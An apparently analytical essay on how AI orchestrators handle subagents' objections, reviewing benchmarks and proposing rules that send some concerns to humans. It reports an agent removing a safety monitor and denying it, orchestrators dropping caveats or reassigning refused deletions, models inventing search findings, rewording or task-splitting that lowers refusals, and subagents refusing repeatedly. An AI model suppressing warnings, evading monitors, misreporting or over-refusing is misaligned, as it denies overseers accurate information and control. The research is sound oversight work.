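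Her work also points to a danger that the conditions could miss, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she attributes the launch decision to it. Each time the joint showed damage, NASA acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and flew again. Each review compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard slipped over the years without anyone deciding to lower it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the problem grew, NASA played it down in briefings to management and ended up treating it as an acceptable risk.

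An orchestrator could drift from filtering into suppression in a single night. It might accept a table that is ten rows short at one o'clock, one that is forty rows short at two because ten were fine, and one that is three hundred rows short at four. It would have a reason, a record and a precedent for each concern it discarded. To prevent this drift, the orchestrator should compare each shortfall with the limit the engineer set at the start, and treat its earlier exceptions as part of the problem.

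### Four hard cases

A subagent refuses to delete a table of invoices that the plan lists as empty, so the orchestrator gives the job to another subagent, which deletes it. The second subagent never saw the objection, so its compliance isn't evidence against it. The orchestrator has suppressed the concern unless it had already answered the first subagent. Similarly, at Thiokol, about ten engineers took part in the discussion off the call, but the four managers then decided without them, and NASA received their decision as the company's recommendation.

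Reassigning work is sometimes right, for instance when the first subagent refused a harmless, authorised task because of a word like "penetrate". The orchestrator should then tell the second subagent what the first one objected to, and log both the refusal and the reassignment.

A caveat can also disappear from a summary without any intent to hide it. In *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, the writer had approved in advance a change to a shared database, which would go through automatically once its tests passed. The change was meant to stop one customer workspace from reading another's data. The report listed 911 tests passed, 29 skipped and none failed. The only test that checked the separation was among those skipped. When it ran, it failed because the account running the queries had privileges that bypassed the new control. The writer caught this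 only because the subagent plainly reported that nobody had yet run the tests against a live database, and gave the command for doing so.

An orchestrator that shortened this report to "all tests pass" would have suppressed the caveat, whether or not the omission also counts as deception. It would have left out the part that would have changed the reader's decision. It may cut the subagent's reasoning, the list of files and most of the numbers, but it has to keep the fact that the main purpose of the change is untested, which it can do in four words ("separation not yet tested"). The summary Lucas got had a similar omission. He heard that the matter was resolved but not that the engineers still objected.

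Suppose next that the orchestrator deletes the old database at five and puts the backup warning, in full, at the top of its morning report. This is suppression too, because the engineer learns of the concern only after it's too late to stop the deletion. If the subagent had raised the warning just after the deletion, the orchestrator could have done no better than report it promptly, and that would not be suppression. If the orchestrator tried to reach her at four and she didn't answer, it should postpone the deletion rather than treat her silence as consent.

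The last case is the engineer who says, on her way to bed, "Don't bother me with these." She is entitled to say it, since it's her sleep, and an orchestrator that wakes her about phone formats anyway is disobeying her. But if she said it after eight messages about accents and date formats, it covers issues like those, not a danger that neither of them had thought of yet. It also can't cover risks that were never hers to accept. While she is still awake, the orchestrator should ask whether she means to include anything that could lose data. It should also let the instruction lapse in the morning, as a control room does with a shelved alarm.

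She may answer that she doesn't want to be woken for anything. The orchestrator can respect that without suppressing the backup warning. It leaves the old database in place and asks her about the deletion in the morning.

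## What experiments show about orchestrators and their subagents' objections

The engineer can let an orchestrator hold concerns back overnight only if it judges them well. A few recent experiments bear on whether today's models do, but most cover only cases where the objection is right.

### One risky subagent among four

The largest experiment uses TRUSTFORK, the benchmark of 1,890 tasks from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In each task an orchestrator works with four subagents. Three are loyal to the user, and the fourth has a private risky goal, such as finishing the job regardless of danger or carrying out an attacker's plan. In one task the user wants to free disk space with a cleaning program that turns out to delete every cache directory. The orchestrator can't open or change files itself, so it has to decide whose report to believe and which subagent to let act.

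The researchers tested 16 systems, which combined eight orchestrating models with three programs for running agents, and collected 27,826 valid runs. When one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still adopted the advice, or left the risky subagent in charge of the work, in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100%.

The 72.0% is an unweighted average of the 16 systems' rates, and it probably comes from a small share of the runs. The paper reports 760 runs in which a risky subagent kept control after a contradiction. If the average is based on those runs, only about 1,050 runs contained such a contradiction, or about 66 per system. The rates for single systems are therefore rough, but an average near 72% would still be bad.

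Checking the files for damage afterwards would not have exposed the problem. Kimi K3, running in a program called OpenCode, had the lowest harm score of all 16 systems, but it went along with contradicted advice 92.0% of the time.

The 72.0% figure includes both orchestrators that considered a correct objection and rejected it and orchestrators that never considered it, so it also doesn't separate bad judgement from suppression.

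Consulting more subagents gave limited protection against unsafe advice. In tasks where at least one subagent gave such advice, the orchestrator adopted it in 63.8% of cases when it chose which subagents to consult, and in 33.5% when it had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread further through the work fell by only about five points, from 28.6%. Consulting all four raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky advice from 16.2% to 35.2%, but it also raised the share with evidence in its favour from 39.0% to 64.5%. When all four were consulted and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

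Even when the orchestrator consulted every subagent, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any subagent's response, and the orchestrator never reassigned work without such evidence. A better filter would not help in these cases, because the loyal subagents had raised no concern that could be discarded.

When contradicting evidence did arrive, the risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since correcting early is easier when the danger is obvious. But once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases, which is good support for requiring an orchestrator to settle a concern before the step it affects.

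The orchestrator was also more likely to keep preferring the risky response after a correction from its own model family (24.0% of tasks) than after one from a different family (3.3%). Copies of one model also tend to share their errors, which is another reason for a company to get its second opinion from a different family.

These results come from tasks with a planted danger, where any objection to the risky advice is correct. An orchestrator that accepted every objection would do well on TRUSTFORK but badly in the database migration, where perhaps four concerns in 200 are real. The benchmark scores unfinished work but doesn't measure false alarms. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the runs. In a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether the risky subagent had kept control. That is accurate enough to establish the gap between 84.0% and 25.0%, but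 not to rank systems a few points apart.

### Objections that never reach the orchestrator

The program that runs the agents decides what the orchestrator receives from each subagent, so it can keep the orchestrator from considering an objection. All three programs launched every subagent the orchestrator asked for, but a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw.

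The three programs did not run the same set of models, so the differences between them can't be attributed to the software alone. Under OpenClaw, the response was safer in 61.0% of tasks with GLM-5.2 and 7.0% with Minimax-M2.5. The programs still ranked in the same order on a related measure. The orchestrator obtained an independent check before acting in 46.8% of tasks under OpenCode, 37.0% under Pi and 19.0% under OpenClaw. Risk spread least under OpenCode and most under OpenClaw.

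The researchers then required a check before any change to the files, with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. This improved six of eight measures under OpenCode and six under Pi, but worsened six under OpenClaw, probably because so little evidence was available for the check. It also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. Hiding each subagent's model identity from the orchestrator improved results more consistently, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

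A company whose orchestrator seems to ignore warnings should therefore first check what the orchestrator received. Telling the orchestrator to take objections more seriously won't help if the subagents' replies aren't reaching it.

### When a search tool refuses

A refusal, unlike a contradiction, gives the orchestrator no answers to choose from. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when a search tool refuses. They ran each of 557 factual questions twice against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the passages that answer it and once without them. An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even when none are useful, but theirs could instead reply that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

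The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that agents declined to answer. In the middle column, the tool behaved normally, but the agent had standing instructions to answer "unknown" if it lacked evidence.

| Agents | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, standing instruction | Tool that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

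Agents in the top row mostly heeded the refusal, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku was the least consistent of them, declining 80.3% of one question set but only 34.2% of the other. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost never heeded the refusal and answered from memory instead.

Search-R1, a small model trained to search, also ignored the refusals. In 72% of the episodes where it then gave a wrong answer, its reasoning reported a finding it had never received. An orchestrator that did this with a subagent's refusal would give the engineer a summary with invented results and no sign that the subagent had refused.

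The two larger Claude models were influenced more by the standing instruction than by the tool. This fits the rule in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that an orchestrator should treat subagents' outputs as information, not as instructions, although Chandradevan and colleagues did not test whether the rule explains the result. If it does, a developer who wants such a model to respect refusals should say so in the orchestrator's instructions, because more forceful refusals from subagents will have little effect.

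For the other models, the wording of the refusal mattered. When the tool added a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown", Haiku declined 23 points more often than after the explanation alone. But when the tool returned its usual passages with a warning that they might be unreliable, the rate of declining rose by less than five points. The agents used the passages and disregarded the warning. A subagent that hands over finished work with a doubt attached is in the same position as that tool, so if the doubt is serious, it may do better to withhold the work until someone responds.

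### When ignoring a refusal is reasonable

Sonnet and Opus had some reason to answer despite the refusals, so they weren't simply being careless. With the refusing tool, they correctly answered 39% of the questions that the index couldn't answer, without any supporting passage. An agent that accepted the refusals would have answered none of them correctly. The refusals indicated only that the index might lack the information, which is no reason to withhold a fact known from elsewhere.

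However, they gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43%. If declining scores zero, answering from memory is better than declining only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about nine-tenths of the credit for a right one. The automatic scoring probably overstates the number of wrong answers somewhat, so the true limit may be a little higher. Even so, answering from memory is hard to justify in a migration where a wrong answer can lose the customer records.

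Ignoring the tool also makes more sense when the tool is unreliable, because an agent that obeys a mistaken refusal loses an answer it could have had. Chandradevan and colleagues triggered most of their refusals using the known answers, so the tool never refused a question it could have answered. Realistic detectors often made that mistake. The most sensitive one they tried, a language model that judged whether the passages supported an answer, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions put to Qwen3-8B but also refused 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

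The orchestrator's independent knowledge matters more than either of these. Suppose a subagent replies, "I searched the backup logs and found no record of a restore test." The orchestrator may have learned in training that companies usually test their backups, but that is almost no evidence about last night's backup at this company. Models such as Sonnet can remember who won an election, but not the contents of a log they have never read. The orchestrator may override "I could not find it" if it has the missing item from another source, such as a log in a folder that the subagent couldn't open.

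A subagent's refusal to do something calls for more caution than its failure to find something, because getting the work done another way doesn't answer the objection. The search experiment doesn't cover refusals of this kind, so the 3.2% doesn't measure how often Opus and Sonnet would respect them.

Even when it is reasonable for an agent to go ahead after a failed search, it can still report the failure. The experiment scored whether each answer was right, not whether the agent told the user that its search had failed. A short note such as "The search found nothing; this is from memory" lets the user decide how far to rely on the answer.

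### Requests that don't provoke an objection

An orchestrator also affects which objections its subagents raise, because it writes their instructions. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful requests both in plain terms and reworded to look like routine work. Models from three of the four families they tested complied more often with the routine wording, while Claude showed no clear change.

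The experiments also tested requests that first passed through a planning model. The planner protected against harm mainly by refusing. When it wrote out steps instead, the model that received them could become more compliant than when it received the routine wording directly. Telling the receiving model that the planner had already approved the task had mixed effects, but telling it to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance.

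These results call for some caution. The researchers wrote the routine versions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that orchestrators reword requests this way on their own. The main tests used small models with no real tools, and the compliance rates from the model that judged the answers were 13 to 28 points higher than those from two other judges. Liu and colleagues trust the direction of the effects more than their size, which seems right.

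An orchestrator can produce the same effect without rewording anything, by cutting the task into small pieces. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines a system in which one model plans and another operates the computer. The researchers took 80 tasks that had gone wrong at least once and varied how much work the orchestrator handed over at a time. The orchestrator itself refused 5 of the 80 when it handed over very small pieces, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once. Writing out the full plan apparently made the danger visible, and the model operating the computer never sees that plan if its work arrives two steps at a time.

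Few objections may therefore mean that the subagents had too little information to object. In the migration, a subagent told only to "drop the tables on this list" has no reason to ask about backups, but it might ask if told that the tables hold the company's only live copy of its customer records. But a subagent instructed to take nothing on trust will probably refuse more harmless work, which models already do fairly often.

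### A hidden orchestrator

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had an acknowledged leader, some had no one in charge, and others had a hidden orchestrator that edited the members' messages and distributed them as policy updates.

Fukui measured "protective behavior" by counting protective words. The groups discussed an invented facility that made increasingly coercive demands on them. Among agents with long ethical instructions, those under a hidden orchestrator used an average of 24.0 such words, compared with 26.1 under a visible leader and 30.7 in groups with neither. Fukui did not count objections or check whether the orchestrator had dropped any. The paper's main result is that a "dissociation" index was about one standard deviation higher with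 a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader. That index rises when agents use more protective words, so the higher score can't be evidence that protective behavior declined.

In another part of the study, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors: a contradiction, a security hole and a buried privacy setting. In all 125 runs the group found at least one error, whoever was in charge, and each error was found in at least 98% of runs. The results showed no sign that the hidden orchestrator suppressed anything, but the errors were so easy for this model to find that the test could hardly have detected suppression.

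The 100% detection rate is also less reliable than it looks, because Fukui scored detection by keywords and all 60 reviews of a clean specification contained some of them too. Most of those matches concerned privacy, which the agents discussed whether or not the specification contained a planted problem. Matches for the contradiction and the security hole were several times more common when the errors were present, so the agents probably did find those, but the scoring doesn't show how many false alarms they raised. Fukui's study provides little evidence for or against the idea that hiding an orchestrator makes it discard valid concerns.

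### Passing cases up through tiers

The most encouraging result comes from *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a system that gives its agents an explicit way to escalate. It arranges medical agents in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent reports the level of risk, its confidence, its reasons, and whether the case should go higher. If any agent asks for escalation, the tier above discusses the case with the tier below and either takes it or sends it back with feedback.

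This arrangement came first on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 points over the next best method. It also beat single-tier versions by more than 3.2%. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most. Putting the strongest model in that tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest model everywhere, and the reverse order did worse. Companies often use that reverse order, with an expensive model in charge of cheap subagents. If the result carries over, they are saving money on the wrong tier, because a concern that the subagents miss never reaches the stronger model above them.

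An ablation, in which researchers switch off one part of a system to see what it contributes, comes close to testing a filter. Without discussion between tiers, every request for escalation goes up automatically, whereas with discussion the upper tier can reject a request. Adding discussion raised the score on one benchmark from 4.81 to 4.89 on a five-point scale. So the power to reject requests did no visible harm, although the discussion itself may account for the small gain.

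The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases that the first wanted to escalate, and the third accepted 70.1% of those from the second. Nobody checked each rejected case to see whether it was a false alarm or a real problem, which is the most important thing to know about such a filter. A better overall score can't show this, because the score could improve even if the filter rejected a few real problems along with many false alarms.

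Kim and colleagues also found that the system asked for a human more often when the last agent was confident, mainly in cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. This makes sense, since an agent can be confident that a case is dangerous, and it means that an orchestrator shouldn't treat a subagent's confidence as a reason to leave people out. In a small test with 20 triage cases, doctors' feedback raised the system's correct answers from 8 to 12 without making any correct answer wrong. The six doctors agreed moderately well on whether each case had needed a human. Kim and colleagues left the effect of the escalations on alert fatigue for future work.

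### Nobody has scored both errors together

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to score an orchestrator on both the real concerns it discards and the needless ones it passes on. TRUSTFORK includes no false objections, and the tiered system's rejections are not graded.

Tests of single agents come closer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information from programming and database tasks, or makes it contradictory, and tests whether the agent asks for help. It counts asking too much as just as bad as asking too little. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also count both errors, and found that some models are so cautious that their thresholds are useless. By their estimate, Llama 3.3 70B would hand over more than half of its decisions even at a known accuracy of 100%. Training helped more than prompting. They trained a small Qwen model to work out the expected cost before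 deciding, and it then chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. But when it wasn't told how accurate its predictions were, it made up a figure, which lowered its score to about 84%.

The closest thing to a joint test comes from medicine. For *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short cases in which an agent must answer, ask, decline or escalate. They penalized a missed escalation five times as heavily as a needless one. Five small open models were told to watch for danger and that misses were worse, but they missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations they should have made. Their stated confidence was little help because it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions.

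Zheng and colleagues then added a simple set of rules to detect warning signs in the text, such as contradictions and dangerous symptoms. Misses fell to between 12% and 24%, while needless escalations rose to between 7% and 17% of the cases that didn't call for one. For the best model, the rules caught 8 more of the 100 cases that needed a human, but added about 12 needless escalations among the other 220. This is a net improvement if a miss counts as five times as bad as a needless escalation, but it might not be one in a hospital where doctors already ignore alerts.

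The rules show that sorting concerns by keyword can be unreliable. One rule, meant to detect mentions of a numb arm, matched "pharmacy, lot number" because those words contain "arm" and "numb". In a separate check, the rules matched none of 30 paraphrases. That result was almost inevitable because the researchers had chosen paraphrases that avoided the listed words, but subagents don't know the listed words either and may not use them.

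A proper test of an orchestrator could combine features of all of these. It would present the same objection in two versions of a task, one where the objection is right and one where it is wrong. The orchestrator could investigate, go ahead or ask a person, with a stated penalty for asking. For example, a subagent would warn in both versions that nobody had tested the backup, but in one version the orchestrator could find the log of a successful restore if it looked. The results should report wrongly discarded objections and needless escalations separately, because companies will disagree about how many interruptions they would accept to avoid losing a database.

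## Concerns that must always reach a human

Nobody has yet measured how often orchestrators discard real concerns, so a company that lets an orchestrator filter them is relying on a judgment it can't check. The company can avoid this for some kinds of concern through mandatory escalation, which requires those concerns to reach a human regardless of the orchestrator's assessment.

### Why a rule can beat judgment

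If the orchestrator's estimates were accurate, a rule that certain concerns must always reach a human could only do harm. With its existing threshold, the orchestrator would already pass on every concern worth asking a human about, and the rule would add some that aren't.

But the estimates are least reliable when the stakes are highest. With $50 million at stake, the warning about exposed customer data was worth raising even if it had only a one in 225,000 chance of being right. By the rule of three, the orchestrator would need a record of about 675,000 similar warnings, all false, to justify discarding the next one. No company has such a record, so the orchestrator has to base its estimate on its impression of a plan it wrote itself.

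Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules for its Claude models. It thinks rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to the backup warning. The third applies because a planted message could persuade the orchestrator that the backup is fine. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its public guidelines for model behavior, adds that explicit rules help when a model lacks context. A model rarely knows how people will use its work or what safeguards exist elsewhere. For example, the orchestrator may not know that another team still depends on the old database.

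A rule still requires some judgment, because somebody has to recognise that a concern falls under it. An orchestrator that wrongly believes the backup is sound may also class the deletion as reversible, and then the rule fails for the same reason as the calculation. The best triggers are therefore facts about the step or the system that a simple program could check, such as "this command deletes production data". The concerns these triggers catch also have to be rare enough that people keep reading them.

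A concern that must reach a human can sometimes wait until morning. If a subagent warns about a backup and a trial restore settles the question before the data is deleted, the orchestrator can include both the warning and the result in the morning report.

### Irreversible harm and danger to life

The backup warning is a clear case of possible irreversible harm.

Taken literally, though, irreversibility covers too much. A script that deletes 300 temporary files takes 300 irreversible actions. Or suppose a subagent objects to the wording of a notice that is about to go to 40,000 customers. Nobody can unsend the notice, but a correction the next day would repair most of the damage. If the rule covers cases like these, the engineer will hear about every outgoing message. The company should therefore limit the rule to losses above a set amount, such as $5,000, after any practical repair. The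 orchestrator would then have to estimate how bad the outcome would be, but not how likely it is, which it is worse at estimating.

Any concern about danger to life should reach a human, with no minimum threshold. Suppose the database belongs to a pharmacy chain, and a subagent reports that the conversion has moved the decimal point in children's doses. Any sensible company would want the orchestrator to alert the engineer, even if that means waking them.

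It is harder to decide whether to report an old complaint in which a customer mentions wanting to die. The danger may have passed three years ago, and the record doesn't show whether anyone replied. Telling the engineer in the morning takes a minute of her time, and she can pass it to someone trained to handle it. The rule would add little work in most tasks, but at a company that runs a crisis line, a large share of the records would qualify. There it would need a narrower trigger, such as a message from the past day that no staff member has opened.

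### Risks that belong to somebody else

Customers never agreed to the migration and can't object to it. If a subagent finds that a link created for the night's work lets anyone on the internet read customers' addresses, a person should hear about it at once.

A rule about harm to outsiders can apply too broadly, because companies affect outsiders in almost everything they do. Suppose the new system will log every customer out at nine in the morning. Thousands of people will lose a minute each, and most companies would impose that without hesitation. Since the whole database is about customers, a rule against any harm to outsiders could apply to a large part of the 200 concerns.

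OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the August one, the new version requires OpenAI's models to have explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms accept. That settles the cases of the open link and the logouts, but the model must still use its judgment in the cases between them, which a mandatory rule is supposed to prevent. Harm to outsiders probably works better as part of a rule about authority, since the serious cases all involve risks that nobody allowed the orchestrator to take.

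Suppose the company's server fills up at three in the morning, and the orchestrator could finish on time by putting the customer records on a rented server abroad. A subagent objects that the company's contracts may forbid this. Only a person can accept that risk for the company, even if the orchestrator estimates it perfectly.

Spending is often less clear. An engineer who asks for "reasonable" costs hasn't said whether the orchestrator may spend $600 on extra computing. Without a written limit, the orchestrator must either guess at its authority, as Mulloy did before the Challenger launch, or ask about everything. The company can avoid most of this by taking ten minutes before the task to write down a spending limit, where the data may go and which systems the agents may not touch, all of which a program can check.

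### Crime, compromise and the orchestrator itself

A subagent finds that an account nobody recognises, created at two in the morning, is exporting the customer table. This has to go to a person immediately, partly because an intruder who can create accounts may also be able to falsify the evidence the orchestrator would use to check the warning.

Suspected crime is less clear-cut. Eleven suppliers that share one bank account may be fraudulent, or they may be subsidiaries of one company. If subagents report every oddity, somebody will investigate many innocent people, so a subagent should have to point to a specific record and explain what seems wrong with it. An attacker could also plant suspicious-looking text to flood the engineer with alarms.

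The engineer may also be the wrong person to tell if she created the account. American banks face the same problem with suspicious transactions, and the law forbids them to tell the customer that they have reported one. A company that wants its agents to report suspected crimes needs to name a second recipient, such as its security team.

When a subagent complains about the orchestrator, the orchestrator's estimate is even less reliable, because it is judging a complaint against itself. Suppose the orchestrator has told a subagent that the engineer approved a change, but the subagent finds no such approval in the instructions it was pointed to. The orchestrator may have made an innocent mistake, such as confusing two tables. But if it is confused about what the engineer approved, it can't reliably decide whether she should hear about the subagent's concern.

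In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). If a subagent had noticed and reported this only to that agent, the report would presumably have gone no further. In September, OpenAI had published six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in which it voluntarily committed to disclosing more.

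Without limits, this criterion would also soon cover too many reports. Subagents often complain that the orchestrator's instructions contradict each other, for example, but the orchestrator can fix that by rewriting them. The rule should cover only reports that the orchestrator has exceeded its authority, misstated an approval, hidden information or interfered with monitoring. Some of these reports will be false alarms, but the engineer can usually check by comparing a quoted message with what she wrote. The reports also need a route to her that doesn't depend on the orchestrator, such as a flag that the surrounding software delivers directly.

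### Objections that survive an answer

The subagent that found 12,000 invoices in a supposedly empty table refused to delete them. Suppose the orchestrator replies that the plan lists the table as empty. The subagent counts again, finds the same 12,000 rows and refuses again. The orchestrator hasn't answered the objection, so somebody other than the orchestrator should review it.

NASA's requirements for managing spaceflight projects (NPR 7120.5) include a formal dissent procedure. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it fully, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The dissent must concern something the person thinks is important enough for higher management to review. When time permits, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and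 notify the level above that. In an urgent case, they can present the dispute orally and write it up later. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal to higher levels, up to NASA's Administrator.

A NASA engineer who disagreed with Reinartz on the evening before the Challenger launch could have used this procedure to raise the O-ring concern with Aldrich. Because it notifies a second level of management, a single manager can no longer stop an objection by failing to pass it on. The joint document would also suit an orchestrator. In the invoice case it could be three lines: the plan lists the table as empty, the subagent has twice counted 12,000 rows in it, and the orchestrator and subagent disagree about whether to delete it.

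But dissenting takes effort and may lose a person goodwill, so people do it less often. A language model has no such deterrent to objecting again. A cautious model may keep refusing forever, while a compliant one may drop a correct objection at the first confident reply. If the subagent that refused to copy the table of addresses has read the engineer's approval and still repeats word for word that it can't confirm any authorisation, it has given nobody a reason to think it is right. With twenty subagents, this could happen several times in a night.

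A subagent's persistence alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt a person. An objection it maintains should reach a human if it can explain what is wrong with the answer, though this can usually wait for the next report. The objection becomes urgent if it also concerns a life, an irreversible loss or one of the other dangers above. The invoice deletion involves such a danger, so the table should not be deleted unless a person has approved it.

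### What people already have to report

Several professions have lists of concerns that must be reported, and AI developers recently became subject to similar lists. The table gives the main triggers and deadlines. The nuclear entries follow the rule as it stood in 2025.

| Rule | What people must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US medical laboratories (42 CFR 493.1291) | Results that indicate an imminent danger to life, or that fall in the laboratory's "panic or alert" range | Immediately |
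| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.72) | A declared emergency, or an emergency departure from the plant's technical limits to protect the public | 1 hour |
| | An unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor | 4 hours |
| | Serious degradation of a main safety barrier | 8 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
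| | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. Its "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, if it causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

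Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act set its starting date at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

All of these lists include danger to life or health. The nuclear and European rules include harm to outsiders, but only the European one explicitly mentions irreversibility. The nuclear rule also covers risks that go beyond someone's normal authority. It lets operators depart from the plant's technical limits when public safety immediately requires it, but they must report doing so within an hour. Only SB 53 covers deception of the people in charge, and only NASA covers a maintained objection. The pattern supports the criteria less than it appears to, because lawmakers write such rules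 mainly to protect the public and would naturally start with deaths.

The way the triggers work is more useful for an orchestrator. Most of them are events, so nobody at a nuclear plant has to estimate the chance of a meltdown before reporting that the reactor shut itself down. The laboratory fixes its alert range in advance, so a technician who finds a dangerous potassium level doesn't have to decide whether the doctor would want a call. The nuclear rule also exempts shutdowns that are part of a planned test, and a company could similarly exempt the deletion of files that its agents created that same night. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report so that the investigation doesn't delay it.

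The deadlines for these duties don't suit subagents' concerns, because most of the duties begin after something has gone wrong, and the report protects the next patient or plant. A subagent usually raises a concern before the harm, when the person can still prevent it, so the concern must reach them before the step it affects. The laboratory's call to the doctor is the closest match, since the patient can still get treatment.

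SB 53 also has a provision that bears on complaints about an orchestrator. The largest developers must give employees who handle these risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company's officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, most of the guidance on when to alert a person relies on judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that it reasonably concludes the user would want, and not to cause severe or irreversible harm in the world even if asked. If there is a risk to life, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has instructed otherwise. That business can restrict what Claude does for users,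 but it can't have Claude withhold information from them in ways that damage their interests. A company that told a Claude orchestrator to keep backup warnings from the engineer would clearly break that rule.

A Claude model that doubts an instruction may refuse openly, but it shouldn't quietly do a worse job. This rule suits subagents because an open refusal gives the orchestrator something to pass on. Anthropic also lets Claude withhold its reasons when that seems prudent. It is usually a mistake for a subagent to withhold them from its orchestrator, because without the reasons nobody can tell whether the refusal needs to reach a human.

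The faults described in the same document include checking in or asking questions more than necessary on simple tasks, and adding needless warnings. Anthropic regards excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm, so a list of concerns that Claude must always raise has to be short.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's October Model Spec has a new oversight principle at the "root" level, which no instruction in a conversation can override. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It must not hide or falsify relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, or disagrees with an authorised decision, it should report this through a legitimate channel if there is one.

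An orchestrator that dropped a subagent's report of a disabled monitor would break this principle. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new version, a model also shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, and should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. An orchestrator therefore can't hand a subagent what it may not do itself, or discard the backup warning just because the database looks like a dummy.

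OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level down to the level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that, according to Claude Opus, the change makes no practical difference given what users could already permit. It could make a difference with subagents. If a company's software gives the orchestrator a user's authority over its subagents, the orchestrator might waive the rule, and a subagent that would have warned about side effects might stop doing so.

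OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A company that needs certain concerns to reach a person should therefore build that requirement into its own software and test it.

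### When everything is reported

The best objection to a mandatory list is that it will grow. After each accident somebody adds the category that would have caught it, and nobody gets credit for removing one. Eventually people receive so many concerns that they overlook the ones the list was meant to protect.

The economist Előd Takáts modelled how this happens among banks that must report suspected money laundering (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011). A bank sees its customers' transactions and judges how suspicious each one is. The government sees only which ones the bank reports, and can investigate only some of them. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but a needless report costs it little. The higher the fine, the less suspicious a transaction has to be before the bank reports it. At the extreme, the bank reports everything, and the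 government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

For example, suppose 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are money laundering, and investigators have time to check 20 reports. If the bank reports the 25 most suspicious transactions, including 8 of the real cases, investigators who pick reports at random will find 6.4 real cases on average. If the bank reports 500 transactions, including all 10 real cases, they will find 0.4 on average.

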